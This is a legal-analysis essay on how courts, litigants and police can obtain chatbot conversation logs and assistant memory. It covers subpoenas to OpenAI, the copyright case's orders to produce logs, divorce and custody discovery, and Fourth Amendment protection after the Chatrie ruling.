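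The second class fits better because a chatbot company sells computer processing. It also covers material created by processing a customer's messages, which describes a saved memory fairly well. An inferred profile that the company keeps for its own use would be harder to include, because the Act protects only what the company holds on the customer's behalf.

Colorado Lawyer also cites *Frank v. Gaos*, a lawsuit over Google's sharing of search terms, and reads the eventual settlement as recognition that search terms are protected contents. That reads too much into the settlement, because the Supreme Court did not decide what the Act protects. It had sent the case back to examine whether the plaintiffs had suffered an injury that allowed them to sue.

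### When the company uses what it stores

The remote-computing definition could exclude many chatbots. The Act protects the contents only if the company isn't authorized to access them for anything beyond storage and processing. Providers that train new models on customers' conversations seem to have that authorization.

A California appeals court accepted a similar argument about social media in *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2024). Adrian Pina, charged with murdering his brother, had subpoenaed Meta and Snap for the brother's records. The court concluded that the companies' "ability to access and use their customers' information" put them outside the Act. Pell and Salgado (2024) objected in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that the ruling upset decades of settled understanding.

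Under the *Snap* reasoning, a chatbot user's protection would depend on the terms of the account. Someone who had refused to let the provider train on their chats, or whose employer's contract forbade it, would have a stronger claim than someone who had allowed it. Even the user with the stronger claim might lose, because providers also examine chats for abuse. Email companies scan messages for spam and malware, so a court that took the reasoning this far would also leave email with little protection. That is a good reason to read the condition more narrowly and treat incidental safety checks as part of providing the service. Training a new model is harder to treat as part of the service.

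The *Snap* decision is persuasive but not binding on other courts while the California Supreme Court reviews it. The court agreed in September 2024 to review the decision, and GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a law firm's summary of the appeal, lists the case as fully briefed since January 2025.

*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes that Congress rewrite the Act's definitions, including that of "processing services", to suit present technology. The proposal suggests that the current text fits chatbots awkwardly, though it does not concede that the text excludes them. On balance, a court should find that the Act covers the words of an ordinary chat, because the user is getting computer processing, paid or free, and Congress meant to protect data that people entrusted to such services. If the provider trains on the chats, however,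 an opponent has a serious argument that the Act does not cover them.

### What the Nassau County judge decided

Justice Fischer did not rely on the Stored Communications Act when she cancelled the subpoena to OpenAI in *Assini v Hayward*. The case began as a business dispute in which Alpha Tech Lending and other plaintiffs accused the company's former president, John Recchio, of breach of contract and unfair competition through a rival venture (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026). Recchio denied the claims and represented himself.

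The plaintiffs asked OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers that Recchio had used to write court filings and messages to their side. They also asked for any that mentioned them, their company or the claims in the lawsuit. They said these records would help them test the basis and accuracy of his assertions.

Fischer relied instead on section 3101(d) of New York's civil procedure rules, which protects material prepared solely in anticipation of litigation. As under the federal rule, an opponent can overcome the protection by showing substantial need and undue hardship. Under her order, OpenAI therefore need not provide the records unless a court orders otherwise.

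The decision does not mention the Stored Communications Act, so it does not establish that OpenAI can refuse civil subpoenas in general. If the Act applied, OpenAI would have to withhold even the tenant's messages about insomnia, which work-product protection does not cover.

Recchio also succeeded because he knew about the subpoena and could challenge it. The plaintiffs have said they intend to appeal, and an appeals court could uphold the result on either ground.

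### The order to keep deleted chats

In the copyright litigation, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations joined later (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The publishers say that the companies built their AI with millions of news articles and that ChatGPT can reproduce some of them. They wanted users' conversations as evidence of what ChatGPT had reproduced, and were not looking for any particular user's.

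In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused at first to make OpenAI keep everything, but she asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that provide for deletion. By May it still had not said whether it would set those chats aside without a court order, and the publishers had suggested in a letter to the court that the number of deleted conversations was significant.

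On May 13, 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that ..." in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The order applied from that day on, even when a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. As the programmer Simon Willison noted, it also covered temporary chats and the output OpenAI supplied to paying software developers, which the company had previously kept for 30 days.

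At a hearing on June 26, District Judge Sidney Stein refused OpenAI's request to lift the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible for a few users, but OpenAI also had to keep chats that people had deleted about a medical question or an argument with a partner, because other users might have been hiding infringement.

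The parties later agreed to end the general duty. Wang approved their agreement on October 9, effective September 26, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) describe in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI could resume ordinary deletion but had to keep the logs it had already set aside. The agreement excluded requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. It also required OpenAI to keep saving chats from certain accounts, identified by internet domain.

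Ars Technica's *OpenAI no longer forced to save deleted chats* reported that the publishers would still have access to the saved chats and could flag more domains. A conversation that an American user deleted in July 2025 may therefore still exist, well past the usual 30 days. If that user is later sued, the opponent could ask a judge to make them consent to its release, although OpenAI might object that it stores the copy separately and only for the copyright case.

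### Twenty million conversations

While the parties argued about deletion, they also negotiated over the logs that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts their number in the tens of billions. In its brief of November 24, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old conversations and must decompress them before it can search the text. The parties therefore agreed on a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million.

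The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and developer accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI began unpacking the conversations and removing identifying details. In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI offered instead to search it and hand over the conversations related to their articles.

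The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their request, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample. OpenAI argued that handing over the other 99.99% would be disproportionate under Federal Rule 26. It cited *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), in which a judge of the same court used search terms to limit the disclosure of users' chats with an automated weight-loss coach. It also pointed out that the Times had claimed reporters' privilege over its own ChatExplorer logs.

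Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on November 10. She said the company had not explained why de-identification and the existing protective order, which restricts who may see the material, were not enough. After she declined to reconsider, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) repeated the objection to Stein and called the disclosure one of the largest transfers of private information a federal trial court had ever ordered.

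Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. He agreed with her that conversations containing no copied articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. That defence depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original, so the publishers have reason to examine how people use ChatGPT. Search terms would also find a copied sentence more easily than a paraphrase. These are good reasons to look beyond exact matches, but they don't obviously require all 20 million conversations, because a smaller random sample could show general patterns of use.

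OpenAI's strongest precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court stopped the financial regulator from obtaining thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting them to relevant ones. Stein found that case different because investigators had recorded the calls secretly, while users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*. He still recognised a privacy interest, but decided that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying information and the protective order were enough to protect it.

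Stein was right that ChatGPT users know the company receives their messages, whereas people on a tapped phone don't know the police are listening. But users who choose to send OpenAI a message haven't thereby agreed to share it with a newspaper's lawyers. The appeals court in *Rajaratnam* also objected to the disclosure of irrelevant conversations, and Stein's answer to that objection depends on his broad view of relevance.

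OpenAI had also argued that Wang should have chosen the option least burdensome to users' privacy. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that Stein replied that the company had cited no case requiring this. He had to decide whether Wang had made a clear error, not whether he would have chosen the same method.

OpenAI's November brief does not cite the Stored Communications Act, although the same federal court had applied it to a defendant company in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), a copyright case. The judge there refused to make YouTube hand over the contents of users' private videos. The Act protects contents whether or not a name is attached, so de-identifying the logs would not clearly have removed the problem. The 20-million-log rulings do not decide whether the Act covers ChatGPT.

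### Users who were not in court

The people who wrote the 20 million conversations were not parties to the lawsuit. Most could not tell whether the sample included them, so they could hardly object to the release of a particular chat. OpenAI argued for their privacy, but it also had its own reasons to keep evidence from the publishers. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), doubted its sincerity, reasoning that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much.

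At least one user, Hunt, tried to challenge the 2025 preservation order directly. According to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, Wang rejected the motion mainly because she regarded users' privacy rights as a collateral issue in a copyright case. She also denied that her order created a mass surveillance programme, saying that "the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency."

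One practical reason to keep users out of the case is that a court could not hear millions of separate objections, many of them identical. But it could have appointed one independent lawyer, who did not share OpenAI's interest in the outcome, to argue for the users as a group. That lawyer could have pressed for a smaller sample, or for a neutral expert to search the records before the publishers saw anything.

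### What survives when the names are gone

De-identification software can remove a name, phone number, email address or account number, but it has more trouble removing details in a story that reveal who someone is. If the tenant's conversation is in the sample and the software deletes their name and street, the text might still mention a move in March, a flat above a bowling alley, a job at the only veterinary clinic in town and a sister with a rare disease. The landlord would recognise the tenant from those details, even if a stranger might not.

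Each fact narrows the possibilities. In a city of a million people, three unrelated facts that each fit one resident in a hundred would, on average, fit only one person together:

1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1

The calculation is only a rough guide because real facts are often related, but it shows why a long conversation can identify someone even when no single line does.

OpenAI gave the court the best-known example of someone being identified from records without names. In 2006 AOL released the searches of 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and two New York Times reporters identified one woman from hers. She had looked up landscapers in her town and several people with her surname. AOL had kept each person's searches together, which made the clues easier to combine. A sample of separate conversations is safer if nothing links a user's chats to each other. Memory weakens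 that protection, because an assistant that recalls earlier conversations may repeat their details in a new one. The sample includes chats from the first months of ChatGPT's memory.

Software could also delete places, jobs, illnesses and family relationships, but that would make the logs less useful as evidence, and it would still miss unusual clues that nobody thought to list. Users' anonymity therefore depends heavily on the protective order, which limits who can read the logs and might recognise someone. Even if nobody is recognised, strangers may still read an intimate conversation, and some users would object to that alone.

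### More logs and a request for sanctions

In November 2025 OpenAI said it would comply with the production order while it continued to appeal. The publishers soon sought more, and on March 9, 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs. These date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as anonymous and recently discovered. The parties still had to discuss privacy safeguards for the logs.

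On July 9 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of destroying evidence by deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI did not immediately comment when O'Brien and Noveck asked about the filing. If OpenAI did have those tools, it could have picked out the relevant conversations much earlier, and the publishers would have had a weaker case for demanding the rest.

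## What happens to the record in a divorce or custody dispute?

A spouse who wants to read the other's assistant memory relies on ordinary discovery rules, but can usually justify asking for more than a landlord could, because a family court may have to trace the household's money, consider how the spouses behaved and decide where the children will live. People talk to assistants about all of these things. Very few published rulings cover these conversations in a divorce or custody case, so older decisions about email, social media and phones are the best guide.

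### Money, conduct and children

Divorcing spouses normally owe each other a full account of their income, property and debts. In California they must provide it even if nobody asks, and a spouse who hides an asset can lose it. Denise Rossi won about $1.3 million in a lottery and divorced her husband without telling him. When he found out, a court gave him all the winnings, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2001.

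A conversation log might contain a draft budget, a valuation of the family business or a question such as "How can I hide a bank account during divorce?", a hypothetical from Weinberger Law Group's *Divorcing?*. That question would justify a closer look at the user's accounts, though it doesn't prove that they hid anything. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a similar situation in a Michigan employment case. A tire salesman had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. His former employer used the exchange to argue that he had tampered with evidence, and the judge ordered him to pay some of its legal fees.

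Every US state now allows divorce without proof of wrongdoing, but courts in some states still consider fault when they divide property or award alimony. In North Carolina, for instance, a financially dependent spouse who had an affair before the separation can lose alimony, so a log that describes the affair would be relevant.

A romance with a companion app is harder to fit into such rules, which concern sex with another person. The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending marriages* quotes a claim that an "AI affair is now grounds for divorce" and reports that more applicants to a British divorce service are mentioning attachments to apps. But since 2022 a spouse in England and Wales has needed only to state that the marriage has broken down. The attachment may explain a couple's separation yet give neither spouse a legal reason to demand the chats.

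A custody dispute can expose the most of the record, because the judge must decide what arrangement is best for the child. That can involve each parent's health, drinking, temper, daily routine and willingness to let the child see the other parent. The evidence must still relate to the child. In *M v F (Children: Treatment of Expert Evidence)*, published by the National Archives, an English judge wrote that the family court "has no business in punishing the conduct of either parent". If a parent called their ex a monster at two in the morning, that matters only if it helps predict how the children will fare.

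| Issue | Records likely to matter | Records a judge could refuse to order |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Uploaded bank statements; questions about moving or valuing assets; plans to delay a bonus | Chats about health, friends or religion with no financial content |
| Fault, where it still counts | Accounts of an affair or of violence | Sexual role-play with a companion app, if the only purpose is to embarrass |
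| Custody | Messages about drinking while caring for the children, threats, or a planned move | Complaints about the ex, or medical questions, with no bearing on the child's care |

Parents also ask assistants for help with problems that worry a court. If a parent admits to drinking too much and then works out how to stop, the log is evidence of both the drinking and the effort to stop. If judges gave weight only to the admission, parents would have good reason not to look for help.

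### Few rulings and a lot of advice

Waldvogel and De Vynck searched public records and local news and found 12 court cases in the previous two years that cited chatbot logs. None of the cases they describe is a divorce or custody suit. The true number is surely higher, since many family cases settle and trial judges often don't publish their rulings.

Courts have mostly encountered AI in family cases in ways that don't involve an assistant's record of its user. LiveLaw's *In Custody Case Before Gujarat High Court* reported in October 2026 on an Indian case in which a mother blamed some of the couple's problems on how much her husband relied on ChatGPT. In the English cases covered by *AI in the family courts*, a family lawyer's newsletter by julia507, people used AI to produce legal arguments, a witness statement and a summary of a judgment.

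Lawyers' advice to divorcing clients relies heavily on *Heppner*, the criminal case about the executive who used Claude. Ward and Smith's *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You to Stop Using ChatGPT* applies it to custody and alimony, and predicts that spouses will demand "all communications with AI-based tools, including prompts, inputs, and outputs". JD Supra's *What Happens When You Ask AI About Your Divorce?* illustrates the danger with an invented parent, Sarah, who asks an AI about a custody hearing late at night. The warnings are sensible, but Ward and Smith go too far in treating the privilege question as closed, because later rulings protected people's own preparation for a lawsuit. A judge could also well refuse a demand as broad as the one they predict.

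Practice may be moving faster than the published law. In *AI chat history*, London (2026) describes a California firm's influx of cases involving AI, especially in family law.

### Can a judge order a spouse to hand over the password?

In *Gallion v. Gallion* (2011), a Connecticut judge ordered a divorcing couple's lawyers to exchange their clients' passwords for Facebook and dating accounts. Stephen Gallion had seen material on a shared computer that made him suspect his wife's accounts held evidence about how she felt about caring for the children. The judge did not allow the spouses to receive each other's passwords or to post messages pretending to be each other.

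Other courts have been much more careful. In *Schreiber v. Schreiber* (2010), a New York judge refused to give a wife a copy of her husband's entire office hard drive. The judge said any new request should include a plan for a neutral examiner to copy the drive and search it for relevant files, and for the husband to remove privileged ones. In *Forman v. Henkin* (2018), an injury case, New York's highest court held that filing a lawsuit doesn't give the other side access to the plaintiff's whole Facebook account, and told judges to tailor each order to the dispute.

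That approach suits assistants better than *Gallion* does. Someone with the password could read years of unrelated conversations, including any preparation for the divorce. They could also alter the record just by using the assistant, because a new question may create a new memory. An export of selected conversations avoids both problems.

### Opening the other spouse's tablet

Some spouses will read the record without waiting for discovery. An assistant may be open on a tablet in the kitchen, and Weinberger Law Group points out that an ex may still have access through cloud backups or shared passwords. The firm sensibly advises people to change their passwords. It also suggests regularly deleting search history, but this is risky once a divorce is likely, because the user may by then have a duty to preserve relevant records.

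In the United States, the legality of looking depends a good deal on how the spouse got in:

- **Reading what is already on a shared device** is the least risky. In *White v. White* (2001), a New Jersey judge let a wife use emails that her husband had saved on the family computer, where she could open them without his password.
- **Guessing a password** may break federal or state laws against unauthorised computer access. The Stored Communications Act also forbids some break-ins, but it may not help the victim. In *Jennings v. Jennings* (2012), a relative got into a husband's Yahoo account by guessing the answers to his security questions. South Carolina's highest court rejected his claim because the emails were not in "electronic storage" as the Act defines it, a phrase that fits chat histories awkwardly too.
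- **Installing spyware** that copies messages as they pass can violate wiretap laws. In *O'Brien v. O'Brien* (2005), a Florida appeals court held that a wife had illegally intercepted her husband's online chats by using software that took constant pictures of his screen.

Courts do not automatically exclude evidence that a spouse obtained illegally. The constitutional rule against such evidence restrains the government, not private individuals. The federal wiretap statute bars courts from using illegally intercepted phone calls and spoken conversations, but not electronic messages. The Florida court nevertheless let the trial judge exclude the wife's screenshots.

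*Civil claims struck due to privacy breach from unauthorized access to text messages* (Cook, 2025) describes an Ontario case in which a 14-year-old took screenshots of his mother's texts and brought her locked phone to his father, who was fighting her in family court. The father then sued her and two friends for defamation and conspiracy. The judge barred him from using the messages and struck out the defamation claims that depended on them, but let him pursue one based on videos that a friend had posted publicly.

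Judges may be less strict about secretly obtained evidence when a child's safety is at stake. CGW (2025), an Australian law firm, describes two cases with different outcomes. In one, the court excluded a parent's secret recordings of a father's private conversations with his children. In the other, it admitted recordings of a husband's abusive language as evidence of family violence. A Canadian ruling published by Nova Scotia Courts says that judges should strongly discourage spouses from secretly taping each other, but notes that courts elsewhere in Canada have sometimes admitted the tapes. By the same reasoning, a judge would probably exclude a stolen chat about an affair but hesitate to exclude one that described hitting a child.

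English courts once often tolerated spouses gathering evidence against each other without going through the court. In *Tchenguiz v Imerman* (2010), a wife's brothers copied her husband's files from an office server because they feared he would hide assets. The Court of Appeal ordered them to return the copies and held that she had to rely on the court's disclosure process.

Even a spouse who lawfully gains access to an assistant's memory may not get reliable evidence. If a couple share an account, its memory may combine facts about both of them, and a note that "the user" drinks every night could refer to either. An English judge ordered a forensic examination of several phones after a father denied sending incriminating messages, according to a ruling published by the National Archives. An assistant account might need similar scrutiny. If a spouse asks the assistant to describe the marriage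 and screenshots the answer, that answer is new text that someone will have to check against the original conversations.

### A companion is not a spouse

American law has two marital privileges. One lets a person refuse to testify against their spouse in a criminal case, and the other protects confidential communications between spouses. Neither applies to a companion app, because a person can't legally marry one. Even if they did apply, they wouldn't help much in a divorce, because most states make an exception for lawsuits between spouses, and many make another for cases about harm to a child.

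Using an assistant could even weaken the privilege that a real marriage provides. In *Wolfle v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that a husband's letter to his wife was not privileged because he had dictated it to a stenographer. A prosecutor could make the same argument if someone used ChatGPT to draft a letter to their spouse.

In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) considers whether the law should change as AI companions improve. In Cheong's story, Brad, an ageing novelist, has shared his life for decades with Amer, a superintelligent companion. The grandparents of Brad's adopted son sue for custody, accuse Brad of psychological abuse and demand 28 years of Amer's records. Thousands of the manufacturer's other customers tell the court that demanding these records is no different from forcing a spouse to testify.

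Cheong takes the comparison seriously but opposes marriage to an AI, partly because a company could change or end the relationship. Cheong would instead protect companion records because they are sensitive, whether or not anyone regards the companion as a spouse. That is a better basis, since courts are unlikely to extend marital privilege themselves. Dickinson Wright's *Spousal Privilege* describes an Ontario judge who refused to extend it even for two actual spouses, leaving that to the legislature. But sensitivity can't settle Brad's case, because if Brad did mistreat the boy, Amer's records might be the best evidence of it.

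### Other people in the record

Someone who confides in an assistant about their marriage may also leave a record of their spouse's depression, a friend's affair or a child's nightmares. None of these people agreed to be part of that record. The spouse may have told the user such things in confidence, and may now have to argue about them in front of a judge.

The record may also be unfair to the user's spouse. Futurism's *Poison Tongue* draws on interviews with more than a dozen people who say chatbots helped end their relationships, most of whom were in divorce proceedings. Several said their spouses had suddenly accused them of abuse. The interviewees may not be reliable witnesses to their own behaviour, but a log can make a one-sided story look better supported than it is. If a user describes a quarrel and the assistant calls the other spouse controlling, that opinion is based only on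 the user's account, and a judge should give it no independent weight.

Children have the least say over the record. Futurism describes a parent who gave ChatGPT a child's message. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that a teenager, R.K.C., had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. After the boy sued several social media companies, defence lawyers put the exchange in the public record, exposing a private family conversation in a case about something else.

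A parent's record of a child's words also raises a hearsay problem. If a mother types that her daughter said she is afraid of staying with her father, the mother generally can't use the message to prove the daughter's fear unless a hearsay exception covers both the message and what the girl said. If the judge gets this wrong, an appeal may not fix it. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes a custody case where the judge wrongly admitted school attendance records at a hearing, but the appeals court upheld the change of custody because it considered the errors harmless.

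Parents can add to the exposure by pasting court papers into an assistant. These papers can include a psychologist's report on the other parent or a child's account of life at home. In *Helmold & Mariya (No 2)* (2025), the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia warned that sharing them this way might break the ban on publishing accounts of family proceedings and might also waive privilege.

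Some courts appoint a lawyer or guardian for the child, and that representative could object to disclosure. A friend or new partner mentioned in the log usually won't hear about the disclosure, so the judge and the lawyers have to consider that person's interests without being asked.

### Narrowing what the other side sees

Suppose a father says that the mother has been drinking while looking after their children, and asks for everything she has told ChatGPT. Discovery rules modelled on the federal ones let a judge limit such a request to prevent annoyance, embarrassment or oppression. The judge might order her to produce only conversations from the past year about alcohol and childcare, with the assistant's replies for context.

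Search terms would help find the relevant conversations, but imperfectly. A search for "wine" would return recipes and miss "I'd had a few before pickup." The mother's lawyer could read the results and withhold preparation for the case. If the father suspected the lawyer had withheld too much, the judge could read the disputed passages in private, as the Texas judge did with Kris Tate's conversations. This protects people well but takes a lot of the judge's time, so a neutral examiner may be more practical for a long history.

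The judge can also order names and addresses blacked out, which matters most if one parent has fled violence and used the assistant to plan where to go. An order can let only the lawyers read certain pages, or forbid the parents from showing any of the record to the children.

Those limits govern what the parents receive. Keeping the material from the public takes a separate decision, often an order sealing part of the court file, and a judge may refuse it. In December 2026, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a California judge made public a Canadian mass shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT in lawsuits against OpenAI. The public has a much stronger interest in those conversations than in a couple's arguments about bedtime. A parent asking to seal a family's chats can point to that difference and to the children's privacy.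 The request should come before anyone files the pages, because sealing them later won't retrieve copies people have already made.

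## When can police read the record?

American police normally get a warrant before asking a provider for the text of a user's conversations. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution probably requires this, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on chatbot records. Its closest decision, from June 2026, concerned the location of a phone. Police can read the conversations without a warrant if the user unlocks a phone and agrees to let them look, as many suspects do.

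### How a company's copy lost its protection

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), police carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A search for evidence of a crime generally requires a warrant. The amendment does not limit police conduct that doesn't count as a search.

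In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cancelled cheques and deposit slips that investigators obtained from his bank. The Court reasoned that he had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the course of their work, and had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline. Under what lawyers call the third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave assistant memory with no constitutional protection, because the user sends every message to a company.

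Email raised this problem before chatbots did. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee held that agents should have gotten a warrant before obtaining about 27,000 of a businessman's emails. The court compared the email provider to a post office, which carries letters and could open them, yet senders still keep their privacy. It left open whether a company could defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would audit and monitor their messages. That question could matter for chatbots because, as Waldvogel and De Vynck report, OpenAI has said that its software scans conversations for signs of danger and flags some for human reviewers.

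The Supreme Court began to adapt its rules in *Riley v. California* (2014). Police may usually search what an arrested person is carrying, including a handbag, but the Court required a warrant to search a phone because it holds so much information. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned records held by a company. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of a suspect's cell-site records, which show roughly where a phone was each time it connected to the network.

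The Court called this a search and refused to apply the third-party doctrine. It said such records reveal far more about a person than bank slips do, because people carry their phones into doctors' offices and private homes. It also said people do not really share these records, because a phone produces them automatically and modern life is hardly possible without one. The Court described the decision as narrow, and lower courts struggled to apply it to other technologies, according to Perkins Coie.

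### The ruling in Chatrie

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left with $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. The officers chose nine to examine further, then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

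On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had conducted a search when they acquired data from Location History, an optional Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six justices in the majority, and Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

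The government argued that Chatrie had shared his movements with Google by turning the service on. Kagan replied that Chatrie had not shared them in the ordinary sense of wanting someone else to see or use them. Google had repeatedly pressed people to enable the service, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their position or how the data might reach the police.

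The government also argued that people could live without Location History, since only about a third of account holders had enabled it. Kagan thought this test unworkable because nobody could know in advance how popular a service had to be before its users gained protection. Sending an email or saving a photo online also takes a deliberate step, but in her view people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

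Chatrie had a stronger claim than Carpenter in one respect, because Google's users consulted their own records. Kagan called Location History "a personal journal of a user's movements", which the user could also edit. She compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

The government's main argument was that two hours of data were too little to count as a search. The Court rejected this as well, because the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much data the police obtain. If the amendment protects chats, police could not avoid the warrant requirement by asking for only one chat.

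Gorsuch would abandon the test based on expectations of privacy and ask whether the police searched someone's papers or effects. He considered the data Chatrie's property because Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and Google had promised to guard it against unauthorised access. Someone who leaves property with a company for agreed purposes still owns it, just as a driver who hands car keys to a valet still owns the car.

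Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, imagined a traveller who lets a travel agency keep a detailed record of their trips and use it to develop its business. He argued that, during the country's first century, a grand jury could have demanded that record without this counting as a search of the traveller. Google similarly used Chatrie's data for its own purposes, such as advertising, and told users that it might share their data with the police. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion in which Alito argued that the Court should not have decided the question in this case.

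### From a map to a conversation

The holding in *Chatrie* covers location data. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) warns defence lawyers that *Chatrie* alone won't protect a chat log and advises them to combine it with *Warshak*. This is good advice because each decision supplies something the other lacks.

*Warshak* protects words that people write, but the email company in that case was carrying messages to somebody else, while a ChatGPT user is writing to the provider's own software. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the provider is the recipient, and that people who tell a recipient something risk having it repeated. But in *Chatrie*, Google was not passing the data on to anyone either, and the Court still protected it.

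The first part of the reasoning in *Carpenter*, about how much the records reveal, also applies to conversations. Location data might show that the tenant from the earlier example was outside the landlord's house at midnight, while the conversation log might show why they went, what they had planned to say and how many nights they had lain awake beforehand.

The second part, about sharing, is harder to satisfy. Chatrie's phone recorded his movements automatically once he had switched the service on, but a user has to type each message to an assistant. The government could also argue that people can manage without a chatbot. But email users type their messages too, and Kagan refused to make protection depend on how many people use a service. Her opinion is mostly about phones, but it would be strange if a conversation lost its protection when the user reopened it on a laptop.

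Her comparison with a journal suits some layers of assistant memory better than others:

- **Saved memories** that the user can read and correct are very close to the journal she described.
- **Conversation logs** resemble the emails and documents on her list.
- **An inferred profile** that the product never displays is nothing like a journal. Gorsuch's property argument would barely reach it, because the user cannot review it or edit it.

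The profile can still be protected. Phone users couldn't see their cell-site records either, and *Carpenter* protected those. A user has not knowingly shared a conclusion that the software drew without telling them, and that conclusion may reveal more than anything they typed. The government's best answer is that the company made the profile for its own purposes, as the bank did with its records in *Miller*. A court should give more weight to what the profile reveals than to why the company made it.

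Providers' privacy policies are less of a problem for users here than in *Heppner*, where Judge Rakoff relied on Anthropic's policy to find that conversations with Claude were not confidential. That ruling concerned privilege and came four months before *Chatrie*. In *Chatrie*, Alito cited similar warnings in Google's terms, but they did not persuade the majority. Kagan also accepted that Google used Location History to improve its apps, so a provider's training on users' chats should not be decisive.

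Speakers on a panel that Perkins Coie describes warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy when an assistant relies on outside plug-ins or several layers of AI agents, because many companies may then have access to the data.

Search history is probably the closest comparison, and it shows why the outcome remains uncertain. Alito wrote that Google searches still fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine", but he predicted that the warrant requirement might spread to all digital surveillance. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, federal courts often find no expectation of privacy in search history.

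In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* reported that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether the Constitution protects the privacy of chatbot histories. Suarez and Mieczkowski still called the law unsettled in mid-July, after *Chatrie*. The better view is that police need a warrant, at least for conversation logs and saved memories.

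Even if a user wins that argument, prosecutors may still be able to use the chats at trial. Under the good-faith exception, courts admit evidence if the police reasonably relied on a warrant that later proves invalid. The trial judge in *Chatrie* said the geofence warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, yet let prosecutors use the evidence. The Supreme Court left the good-faith issue to the appeals court. The warrant rule therefore helps users mainly by making the police justify a search to a judge beforehand.

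### What the statute and the companies require

Congress set its own rules for these requests in section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act. If the Act covers chatbots, which no court seems to have settled, the police need different documents for different records:

| What the police want | What section 2703 requires |
|---|---|
| Contents in "electronic storage" at a communication service for 180 days or less | A warrant |
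| Older contents, or contents held by a remote computing service | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the user |
| Name, payment details, session times and internet addresses | A subpoena |
| Other records about the account | A court order based on specific facts that show their relevance, or a warrant |

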